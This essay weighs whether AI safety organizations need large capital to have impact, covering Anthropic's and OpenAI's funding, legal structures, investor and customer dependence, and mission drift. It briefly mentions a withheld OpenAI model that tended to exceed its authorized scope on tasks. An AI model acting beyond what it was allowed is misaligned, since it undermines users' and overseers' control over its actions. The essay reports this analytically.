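# Whether AI safety organizations need large capital to have an impact

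## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The stated purpose of AI safety organizations is to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Some are companies that sell AI products, some are charities funded by donations, and some are public institutes funded by governments. Most believe that advanced AI could do great damage, either because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its makers never intended. They disagree about how an organization can influence the outcome, and in particular about how much money that takes.

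OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, have each argued that an organization that wants AI to go well has to work at the forefront of the field, which is expensive. When OpenAI (2019) announced a new corporate structure that could take investors' money, it said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Critics answer that an organization that depends on money from investors and customers will end up putting their interests ahead of safety when the two conflict. Others doubt that working at the forefront is necessary, and point to small groups funded by donations or public money that have had influence without building anything large.

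*Capital* here means enough money to build or rent large computing capacity, whether it comes from investors, lenders, customers or donors. An ordinary operating budget that covers salaries, an office and a modest amount of computer time does not count, even if it runs to millions of dollars a year. The gap between the two is now very wide. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing lists an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and agreements running into 2029 to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a rival developer. Such agreements mostly buy *compute*, the chips and data-center time that a company uses to train, run and study its models. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day.

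*Mission impact* is a change in how people build, use or govern AI that serves the organization's stated purpose and would not have happened without it. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because even a company with millions of users and seats on government panels has no mission impact if others would have brought about the same changes.

### Three readings of "capital is a prerequisite"

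The claim that safety organizations need large capital can mean at least three things, and evidence that refutes one may not weaken the others.

Read strictly, the claim is that no organization has mission impact without large capital. One group with an ordinary budget that changed how a developer or a government handled AI would refute it. A company that raised billions and achieved nothing for safety would show only that large capital is not sufficient, which is consistent with the claim that it is necessary.

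On the channel-bound reading, capital is necessary for some routes to impact but not for others. An organization needs a leading model to demonstrate how to run one safely, whereas a witness can address a parliamentary committee at little expense. A counterexample counts only if it comes from the same route. A small institute that gets a law changed, for instance, doesn't refute the claim that only builders can set engineering practice. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) fits this reading. It argues that safety researchers must study frontier systems, which takes an institution able to work with large models, but also that a wide range of public and private actors should support safety research. The call for wide support suggests that the largest organizations are not the only ones that can contribute.

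On the weak reading, the claim is only that capital helps. Hardly anyone would deny this, because a group with more money can hire more people and run more experiments. Agreeing on it therefore settles very little, and leaves open how much the extra money adds to an organization's impact and what the organization gives up to get it.

People can easily confuse whether a safety organization needs billions to train a leading model with whether it needs billions to have an impact. Training a leading model does cost billions. But it only follows that a safety organization without billions is irrelevant if building such models is the only way to have an impact, and that claim needs its own evidence.

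The opposing claim, that dependence on commercial money erodes safety work, needs the same treatment. Its holders fear *mission drift*, the gradual movement of an organization's conduct away from its stated purpose. If they mean that dependence always causes drift, one company that kept its commitments at real cost over a long period would refute them. If they mean that it usually does, somebody has to count cases, and there are only a handful of safety-minded frontier developers to count. A more careful version is that dependence erodes safety work unless certain safeguards exist, such as directors with no financial stake. Testing this version requires looking at moments of strain, because a safeguard that has never been under pressure has not yet been shown to work. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says similarly in the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises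 to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes if and when the public benefit becomes costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, gives investors a concrete version of this test, which is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

The two claims are independent, and a person can accept both. Someone who believes that only builders can set engineering practice and that builders always drift will conclude that the route exists but that no safety organization can use it for long.

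### The routes to impact

Five routes to impact come up often in the dispute. The first is to build models and set an example for other developers. For instance, a developer may publish a *frontier safety policy*, which states the safeguards it requires at each level of model capability, in the hope that customers, staff and regulators will expect the same of its competitors. The claim that competitors do follow is known as the *race to the top*. The second route is research. A method for finding or fixing dangerous behavior has an effect once developers use it, and it may not matter who invented it. The third is testing, which has an effect when a result leads a developer to delay or change a model, or gives a government information it lacked. The fourth is work on law and policy, which aims at rules that bind every developer, including those with no interest in safety. The fifth is public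 argument, which changes what voters, journalists and engineers regard as acceptable, and is probably the hardest to trace to a result.

Which route matters most depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be, and nobody knows that yet. Anthropic said that if safety is difficult but achievable, its main contribution would be to identify risks and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. If safety is essentially unachievable, it said its job would be to gather evidence of that and warn the world's institutions so that they could act to prevent dangerous AI. In that case it would have influence through policy and public argument, which organizations that don't build models can also use, although Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence.

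What an organization is, and who pays for it, largely settles which routes it can take.

| Kind of organization | Usual sources of money | Routes open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with a safety mission | Investors, lenders, customers | All five, including practice set by example |
| Nonprofit research group | Donations, foundation grants | Research, public argument, some policy advice |
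| University laboratory | Public and foundation grants, company gifts | Research, expert advice to lawmakers |
| Independent evaluator (an outside body that tests models or checks a developer's safety claims) | Donations, grants, fees or free model use from developers | Testing, research on test methods, advice on standards |
| Public institute | Taxes | Testing, research, advice inside government |
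| Policy or advocacy group | Donations, membership fees | Law and policy, public argument |

Only the frontier developer needs capital by definition. In principle, a government or a very rich donor could also pay for computing on that scale, and the organization would then depend on that funder rather than on customers or shareholders.

### Capital and access

Much of the argument about research and testing depends on the difference between capital and access. *Access* is permission to test or study a model. It ranges from ordinary paid use, available to anyone with a credit card, to inspection of the model's internal parameters and of company records. An organization with access can examine a frontier model that somebody else has paid for, even if it lacks the capital to make one.

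Several of Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier seem to be reasons for access. It wrote that the most serious problems may arise only in near-human-level systems, and that progress on them is difficult or impossible without access to such systems. If so, safety researchers need access to a frontier model, but their employer doesn't necessarily have to own one, unless owners refuse outsiders the kind of access the work requires. Anthropic also wanted an organization with the practical knowledge to put new safety research into real systems quickly, and that does require an organization that builds models. In the same document, Anthropic announced a plan to let an independent, external organization evaluate its models, which would give that organization access without the capital needed to build them.

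A developer can usually narrow or withdraw access to its models. Paid use shows how a model answers but reveals little about why. An evaluator that wants more access has to ask the developer, and may hesitate to publish findings that would annoy a company it has to ask again next year. A law requiring developers to give evaluators access would remove much of this difficulty. With enough capital, an organization can work without asking rivals for permission, though it then has to keep its investors willing to fund it.

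### Nonprofits, capped-profit companies and public benefit corporations

Legal form determines whom an organization may pay and whose interests its directors must weigh, and so what kinds of capital it can attract.

A nonprofit may not distribute its profits. The IRS guidance page *Inurement/private benefit* states that no part of a US charity's net earnings may benefit a private shareholder or individual. Hansmann (1981), in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation*, called this the nondistribution constraint and pointed out that nonprofits may still make a profit. Many earn large surpluses, which they must put back into the services they exist to provide. But because a nonprofit can never pay a dividend, it has no shares to offer investors and has to grow on gifts, loans and its own surpluses. Hansmann thought this handicap was the best justification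 for exempting nonprofits from corporate income tax, at least in industries where they are likely to serve consumers better than for-profit firms would.

In an earlier and more famous article, published in 1980, Hansmann explained why people might trust the nonprofit form. His answer was "contract failure", which Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, illustrate with hospitals. A patient in an emergency cannot compare services or bargain over them, and is somewhat reassured if the hospital has no shareholders to enrich. The same reasoning applies to donors, including those who fund research into whether AI models deceive their users, because they pay for work that other people receive and seldom see whether it was any good.

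Legal scholars have disputed the theory ever since. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that it confuses donors with customers and helps explain only nonprofits that live on donations. That objection matters little here, since many AI safety nonprofits do live on donations. Hwang and Lund note that nonprofits also control breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can judge the product well, and propose that a shared purpose keeps managers and staff in line where shareholders otherwise would. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) raises a bigger problem for donors, because it finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than firms. The nondistribution constraint removes one motive for cutting corners but leaves others, such as salaries, prestige and the wish to keep a large donor happy.

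OpenAI created the *capped-profit* company in 2019 because, it said, no existing structure properly balanced raising capital with serving its mission. Investors put money into a partnership controlled by a nonprofit's board. Their returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first round, and everything above the cap went to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, the cap on a $10 million investment would take effect only after the investment had generated $1 billion. To protect the mission, investors and employees also signed agreements that put it ahead of their returns. Only a minority of board members could have a financial stake, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

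OpenAI's business is now a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), as is Anthropic. A PBC is a for-profit company whose legal form doesn't cap returns. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This gives directors room to refuse money. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must focus on getting the best price. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026) established that PBC directors have no such duty.

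The law protects directors who put profit ahead of the mission almost as much as those who put the mission first. A decision about how to balance the two stands if it was informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment could have approved it. Directors owe no duty to the public the company promises to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $1 trillion, 2 percent is $20 billion, so a listing makes such a suit much easier to bring, though no easier to win. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, Michael Dorff of the UCLA School of Law compares a public benefit corporation to a workout buddy, who makes you more likely to go to the gym but can't force you to. Some companies therefore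 add a separate body with power over the board, such as Anthropic's *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, whose trustees hold no financial stake and elect some directors.

### Why impact is hard to measure

Knowing whether an organization had mission impact requires comparing the actual world with one in which the organization never existed, which nobody can observe. If a rival adopts a safety policy a few months after a safety-minded developer does, the rival may have copied it, or both may have responded to the same pressure from governments. The problem is just as bad for a small advocacy group that claims credit for a law that had many other supporters.

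An organization's impact includes any harm it causes. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety-motivated research could accelerate the deployment of dangerous technologies. A developer might therefore improve its rivals' safeguards while also hastening the arrival of the systems that need them, and there is no agreed way to weigh the benefit against the harm. The absence of disaster doesn't prove much either, because, as Anthropic also observed, a world where AI safety is unachievable may look harmless until very powerful systems exist.

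Most of the available evidence comes from the organizations themselves. A Delaware PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but under the Delaware Code its board chooses the objectives and the standards of measurement. The PBC need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the company says in its prospectus that it cannot assure investors it will achieve its purpose. Nonprofits have a similar reason to present their own record favorably, since they have to persuade donors to give again.

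Stronger evidence includes dated documents showing that a developer changed a model after an outside test, or that a legislator took a clause from a particular proposal. A decision that cost an organization revenue is better evidence of its priorities than a mission statement, but it doesn't show whether anyone else acted differently as a result.

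## The case that safety influence requires large capital

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made the fullest version of this case, in parts spread across essays, a message to staff and the paperwork for the company's stock market listing. Together, the parts form an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not safety-minded people take part.
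2. The companies at the frontier have more influence than anyone else on how the industry builds it.
3. Staying at the frontier costs billions of dollars a year.
4. Donors cannot supply that much money.
5. Therefore, a safety organization that wants this influence has to take money from investors and customers.

Anyone can check the premises about cost and donors against published accounts, though whether they are true may change from year to year. The premise that somebody will build powerful AI anyway is a forecast about how companies and governments will behave. The premise about influence could be tested in principle, but influence is so hard to measure that in practice people rely on judgment.

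The conclusion also depends on a judgment missing from the list, that a careful company at the frontier does enough good to outweigh the harm of adding to the competition. Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to everyone else. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, who quotes this passage to attack it, thinks the real danger is that the rich and powerful will monopolize the technology. On that view, another well-funded company that keeps its models private adds to that danger.

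Even if every step holds, the argument supports only the claim that safety organizations need large capital to have influence by building models.

### Whether somebody will build it anyway

The forecast rests partly on a technical trend. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. In 2019, several of its future founders had developed *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model improves as it gets larger and is trained on more data. If larger models are reliably better, anyone with enough money has a reason to build one. Anthropic also thought spending could grow much further, because training a model in 2023 still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. It acknowledged that progress might slow or stop, and that its whole view might be wrong, but it thought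 continued progress was more likely.

The trend shows what developers could build if they kept paying for larger models, but whether they will depends on investors, governments and competitors. The forecast therefore also needs a claim about how people will behave. Amodei (2026) made such a claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he explained why Anthropic had sought "a middle way". He wrote that rushing to build AI would be reckless, but refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Anthropic therefore set out to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety.

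That passage gives two reasons to build AI. One is that other people, possibly worse ones, will build it anyway. The other is that AI will do a great deal of good, which would be a reason to build it even without rivals. The founders' letter that accompanied the listing also makes the second point. In the passage that Anthropic displays on its listing page, the founders write that AI, if managed well, could speed up science and economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. But only the prospect of worse builders explains why a safety organization in particular should build AI, because companies with no safety mission would be glad to sell cures too.

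In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again gives both reasons without separating them, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The claim that a pause is infeasible is a forecast, which a treaty or a law could prove wrong. Amodei would presumably still consider a pause undesirable if it became feasible, because that is a judgment about benefits and risks.

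Critics reply that the forecast helps to make itself true. A company that builds AI because others will anyway gives the next company the same reason to build it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is. The Week's *Anthropic* reports a similar complaint from Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who says that the industry's leaders all present progress as unstoppable and that people are still free to reject that.

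This objection is weaker if the forecast is only that powerful AI will arrive eventually, and stronger if the forecast is that it will arrive just as soon. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, which was already training large models and would very likely have continued without them. It is much less clear that the field would have moved as fast. Amodei concedes that a company that is ahead "also accelerates the field". If joining brings powerful AI sooner, it leaves less time for safety research, which could be a reason not to join even if powerful AI was certain to arrive eventually.

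Amodei no longer treats the pace as fixed, either. In September 2026 he proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate to limit the rate of progress, with government support where there are legal obstacles, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. If such limits are achievable, somebody will build powerful AI at full speed only if the world fails to adopt them. The premise still holds fairly well for one company acting alone, since its stopping wouldn't stop the others. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated, not the ones it hoped for.

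### How a company at the frontier would influence the rest

Anthropic's early case for large capital was mostly about research. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, from 2023, reported the company's belief that leading on safety took more than theory and white papers. By 2025, Amodei also hoped that Anthropic's growing commercial weight would help him influence the industry's direction, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

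Amodei has since described how competition for staff can drive the race to the top by pushing rivals toward better safety practices. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks those who accept to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

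This partly answers an old complaint by Matuschak. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on *Core views*, he asked why other developers would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work, and found no discussion of the matter. On Amodei's account, they did so because they were losing recruits. His evidence is his own recollection, however, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks it could mislead companies. A candidate may cite a practice only to seem a good fit at Anthropic, and the company that lost the candidate then misjudges how much recruits care about it.

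Matuschak also objected that *Core views* didn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to speed up. Amodei's story about hiring doesn't answer this objection. It shows how a good practice might spread from Anthropic to its rivals, but the same competition for staff and customers could spread bad practices from its rivals to Anthropic, and Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

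### What staying at the frontier costs

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That was nearly four times the $2.3 billion it spent in the same months of 2025, and more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025.

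Anthropic has promised to spend far more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, about four and a half times its rate of spending in early 2026. Some of the money is due much sooner. Hindustan Times reports that the agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

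These sums confirm that the frontier is expensive, but they overstate the cost of being there for the sake of safety. The compute is used both to develop models and to run them for paying customers, so a developer with fewer customers would need less of it. Safety research takes a small share. Anthropic has said that 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. People who accept the argument would say that the other 94 percent keeps the company at the frontier, which gives its safety work influence. That may be true, but the case then depends heavily on how much influence a place at the frontier gives.

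Anthropic has also spent little of the money it raised from investors. Mint reports that it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and that at the end of June 2026 it still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. On those figures, it had used less than $10 billion of investors' money in six years. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so customers covered nearly all of its running costs, and staying at the frontier that year depended mainly on keeping them. The unspent money still matters, because a supplier is unlikely to set aside data centers for years for a customer that might be unable to pay.

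### Whether near the frontier would be enough

A company might get most of the influence for much less money by staying slightly behind the leader. Anthropic's own writings are consistent with this. In *Core views*, it warned against safety research that deals only with systems "far behind the frontier", which doesn't rule out being slightly behind. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz picks up on this point. He thinks that what Anthropic calls the top is still woefully inadequate, and that racing toward more powerful AI to bring rivals up to that standard isn't worth it if a company can also do so from second place.

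Anthropic seems to have started out close to this position. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. When it began releasing Claude, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. *Core views* also says that the company generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, one critic claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critic says Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

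The accounts allow a rough estimate of how much a company would save by following a year behind Anthropic. If it had spent in the first half of 2026 what Anthropic spent in the first half of 2025, its compute would have cost $2.3 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026. Few donors could supply even that much for six months. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's 2025 spending also reflects having fewer customers, and because the price of a given level of capability changes over time.

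Customers may not stay with a company that falls behind. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 partly because its models had done poorly for a while compared with those of OpenAI and others. But revenue still grew by about 45 percent that quarter, so Anthropic could probably be somewhat behind for a while without serious harm to its business. One quarter can't show whether it could stay behind for years, as a deliberate policy of second place would require.

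A company that holds back also can't choose its distance from the frontier precisely, because it has to decide on a model's size and start training months before it knows what rivals will release. A developer that aims for second place may end up first or fourth. Its managers also have to explain the aim to staff and investors who would prefer to lead.

### Whether donors could pay instead

Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of AI safety work that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, had granted roughly $4 billion in total by early 2026, much of it to causes unrelated to AI, such as global health. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 was more than twice that total. The same $4 billion would cover less than six weeks of the SpaceXAI agreements at full capacity.

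The Week reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, about twenty times what Coefficient Giving had granted in its entire history. Donations therefore seem unable to fund a developer of Anthropic's size, as the argument assumes. OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit, had reached the same conclusion by 2019, when it turned to investors.

The comparison is limited because the grants one funder chose to make don't show how much all donors together could give if they decided a nonprofit frontier developer was worth funding. Donors might also fund a smaller developer that trained models for research and had no customers. It would cost much less to run than Anthropic, but without revenue it would need donations every year.

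A bigger gap in the argument is that governments could also provide the money. They paid for both of the projects Anthropic used as comparisons in *Core views*, the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. So the failure of donations doesn't by itself show that a safety organization must sell shares. The argument must also assume that governments will not pay for a frontier developer with a safety mission, or that they would make worse owners than shareholders. Both are plausible, since a government might well want such a laboratory for military purposes, or cut its budget after an election. But these are judgments about politics, and the figures on philanthropic giving don't support them.

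### Whose money, and how much of it

A safety organization that depends on investors and customers for money must decide which of them to refuse. In July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes its main points. Amodei accepted that the investment would "enrich dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it. But he argued that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without this capital it was "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He thought it was difficult to run a business on the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success.

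Amodei's message supports only the weak version of the claim about capital, that money helps. He wrote that the money would be a very large benefit and that doing without it would be harder, but he did not write that Anthropic would fall off the frontier. The benefit therefore has to be weighed against what the company gives up. Amodei had earlier argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states can't overpower them. He can hold that view and still accept Gulf money if the investors receive a financial return and no say over the technology. But investors with no formal say can still decline to join the next funding round, and a company that expects to need another round has a reason to keep them content.

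A blunter line from Amodei circulates without its context. TechRadar made it a quote of the day under the headline *"Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant"* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). On its own, the line could mean that a company has to give up some of its values, or it could describe a trap that Amodei believes a company can escape. The "middle way" passage fits the second meaning better, since he claims there that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially at once. The line alone doesn't support quoting it as a confession.

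The most difficult objection is that this argument sets no limit on how much capital a company needs. A company that needs to be at the frontier has to keep up with its rivals' spending. When one developer doubles its compute, the others have a reason to follow, and their spending gives the first a reason to double again. The company can therefore use the same argument to justify each round of fundraising. In 2026 Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in an announcement published by the investor GIC that new funding would help the company to "stay at the research frontier". A few months later Anthropic was selling $81 billion of shares.

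The same reasoning can justify taking risks as well as raising money. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Jasmine Sun of The New York Times, quoted in The Week, expects Anthropic to spend the money from the listing on compute so that it gets there first. Yet in September 2026 Amodei had named recursive self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down, and had written that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A prospectus lists anything that might hurt the business, so a warning in it is weaker evidence of a plan than a budget would be. Still, a company that believes it must keep up with its rivals to have influence will find it hard not to pursue recursive self-improvement, because staying out could leave it further behind than anything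 else.

Anthropic's *Core views* announced a plan to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if safety standards could be met. By 2026 the company had loosened its commitments, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral ones no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the research institute GovAI largely agreed with him that no company can solve the problem by itself, but it also warned that many companies had modeled their own policies on Anthropic's. Anthropic had used the premise about rivals to justify raising money, and it now used the same premise to justify relaxing a limit on what it could build with that money.

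Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That limit depends on risk and could take effect at any level of spending. To limit the race itself, he looks to legislation and to agreements among companies and governments, which would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Mowshowitz similarly reads the prospectus as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. This position is consistent, and if the limits on the race come, each company will need less money to keep its place. Until then, the argument doesn't include a point at which a safety organization should stop raising money and accept a smaller role. An organization that wanted such a point would have to set it on other grounds, preferably before competition made it hard to keep to.

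## The case that commercial dependence erodes safety work

Critics of safety-minded AI companies mostly accept that money buys a place at the frontier, but they object to the dependence it creates. A company that needs money has to satisfy the people who provide it, and those people usually want something other than safety. The critics expect the company to gradually give in to them, until its safety work no longer achieves what the company raised the money to do.

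Commercial dependence can erode safety work even when everyone acts in good faith. Much of the criticism comes from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supported Anthropic early on. One critic in the movement, worried about the company's growing wealth, wrote that "sincerity is not a firewall against structural capture", meaning that honest people can still end up serving whoever pays them.

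### Resource dependence and mission drift

The critics' case fits *resource dependence* theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978 in *The External Control of Organizations*. According to the theory, whoever controls a resource that an organization cannot do without gains influence over its conduct. That influence is greater when the resource is more important, when its owner has more freedom to decide who gets it, and when the organization has fewer other sources. A bakery that can buy flour from only one mill is more vulnerable to pressure from the mill's owner than a bakery with ten mills to choose from. The owner may never need to make a threat, because the baker can guess what the owner would object to.

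The theory covers donors and governments as well as investors, and it doesn't specify whether their influence helps or harms safety work. An investor who cared mainly about safety would push a company toward it. Critics who argue that commercial dependence erodes safety work must therefore also assume that investors, customers and suppliers usually care more about growth, price or speed than about safety.

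In 2014, Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair wrote about mission drift in organizations that pursue a social purpose by selling things. They distinguished organizations whose customers are the people they want to help, such as lenders to the poor, from those whose customers pay for work that helps somebody else. A lender can still drift, for instance by moving to richer borrowers. But when customers and beneficiaries are different people, managers can neglect the beneficiaries without losing sales.

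Frontier developers sell largely to businesses, but their safety mission is supposed to benefit everyone, including people who never use AI. Rising sales are therefore a poor measure of whether the mission is going well.

### Investors' rights and expectations

Investors have formal rights, such as votes for some directors, but they also have influence because a company may need their money again. In a 2025 message to staff about raising money in the Gulf, Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of future investment could give investors "soft power". He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without accepting conditions, and to refuse if investors asked for them. Critics doubt that a company can keep refusing for long while it is planning its next funding round.

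Since its stock market listing, Anthropic no longer has to persuade a few large investors every few months, but thousands of shareholders can sell whenever they dislike a decision. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, the shares rose 17 percent in one day soon after the listing. A share price mostly reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a pause could destroy much of Anthropic's market value even if the company stayed profitable.

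OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to share some of this concern. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reports that he ruled out a listing in 2026 and said he wanted to focus on the mission without the challenges of a newly public company. But staying private doesn't free OpenAI from investors. It had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including stock-based compensation, and it needs funding to cover the cash portion.

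The companies' best reply is that profit gives them the freedom to refuse demands. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55 percent of revenue a year later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. A company that covers its own costs can turn down an investor who wants too much, and it may also be able to turn down a customer. Anthropic refused to remove certain guardrails for the US Department of Defense, citing concerns about mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

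This reply answers concerns about investors who supply cash fairly well, but it is weaker on concerns about shareholders who expect growth. It also implies that Anthropic's dependence shifted to customers, whose money replaced that of investors. The company could not have paid for its computing without investors in 2025, but by mid-2026 it needed customers' money to do so, and customers' wishes now matter more to its survival.

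### Customers' demand for speed

Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to its filing. That is about 5 percent each on average, so losing one would hurt but probably wouldn't endanger the company. The Indian Express reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 2026.

Customers can put pressure on an AI company even when it has so many that no single one is likely to be able to dictate terms, because most would prefer a more capable model and can move quickly to whichever company has one. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as nearly $4.6 billion, of which about $3.8 billion came from customers who pay for what they use. Those customers can spend less without waiting for a subscription to run out. If a safety review delays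 a release while a rival's new model goes on sale, revenue could fall within weeks.

Amodei replies that customers want safety too. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, a frontier developer is more like Ebrahim's lender to the poor, since its customers would be paying for what its mission requires.

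He is probably right about part of the problem, because a bank doesn't want a model that leaks its data or deletes its files. But the bank loses nothing in particular if the same model helps a stranger design a pathogen, and it may never learn that the developer skipped a test for that. Commercial demand funds protection against harm to the customer much more reliably than protection against harm to other people.

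Even within the shared part, customers want things that conflict. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorized scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less lazy than earlier ones but fell short on staying in scope. Customers would like a model that keeps trying, but such a model is also more likely to exceed its authorized scope.

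OpenAI's decision shows that developers don't always release what customers are waiting for. It is weaker evidence that they would hold back a model to protect third parties, because a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. A clearer test would be whether a developer held back a model that customers liked and that was dangerous only to other people.

Rules that bound every developer would reduce the pressure, since customers couldn't leave for a rival that had cut corners. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers all commit not to train beyond certain measured levels of capability until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Altman endorsed the idea. Critics of commercial dependence might cite the proposal as support, because it implies that companies find it hard to hold back alone.

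### Suppliers that also invest and compete

SpaceXAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply computing capacity to Anthropic, their rival. The last three also resell its models, and Amazon and Google are investors. Sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms made up 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Reuters calculated that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

According to Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, this should give the suppliers considerable influence, because compute is essential, few companies can provide it on this scale, and the same few also control access to customers. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its reliance on a small number of partners could lead to conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". Reuters adds that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and terms, which could affect how they allocate computing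 capacity.

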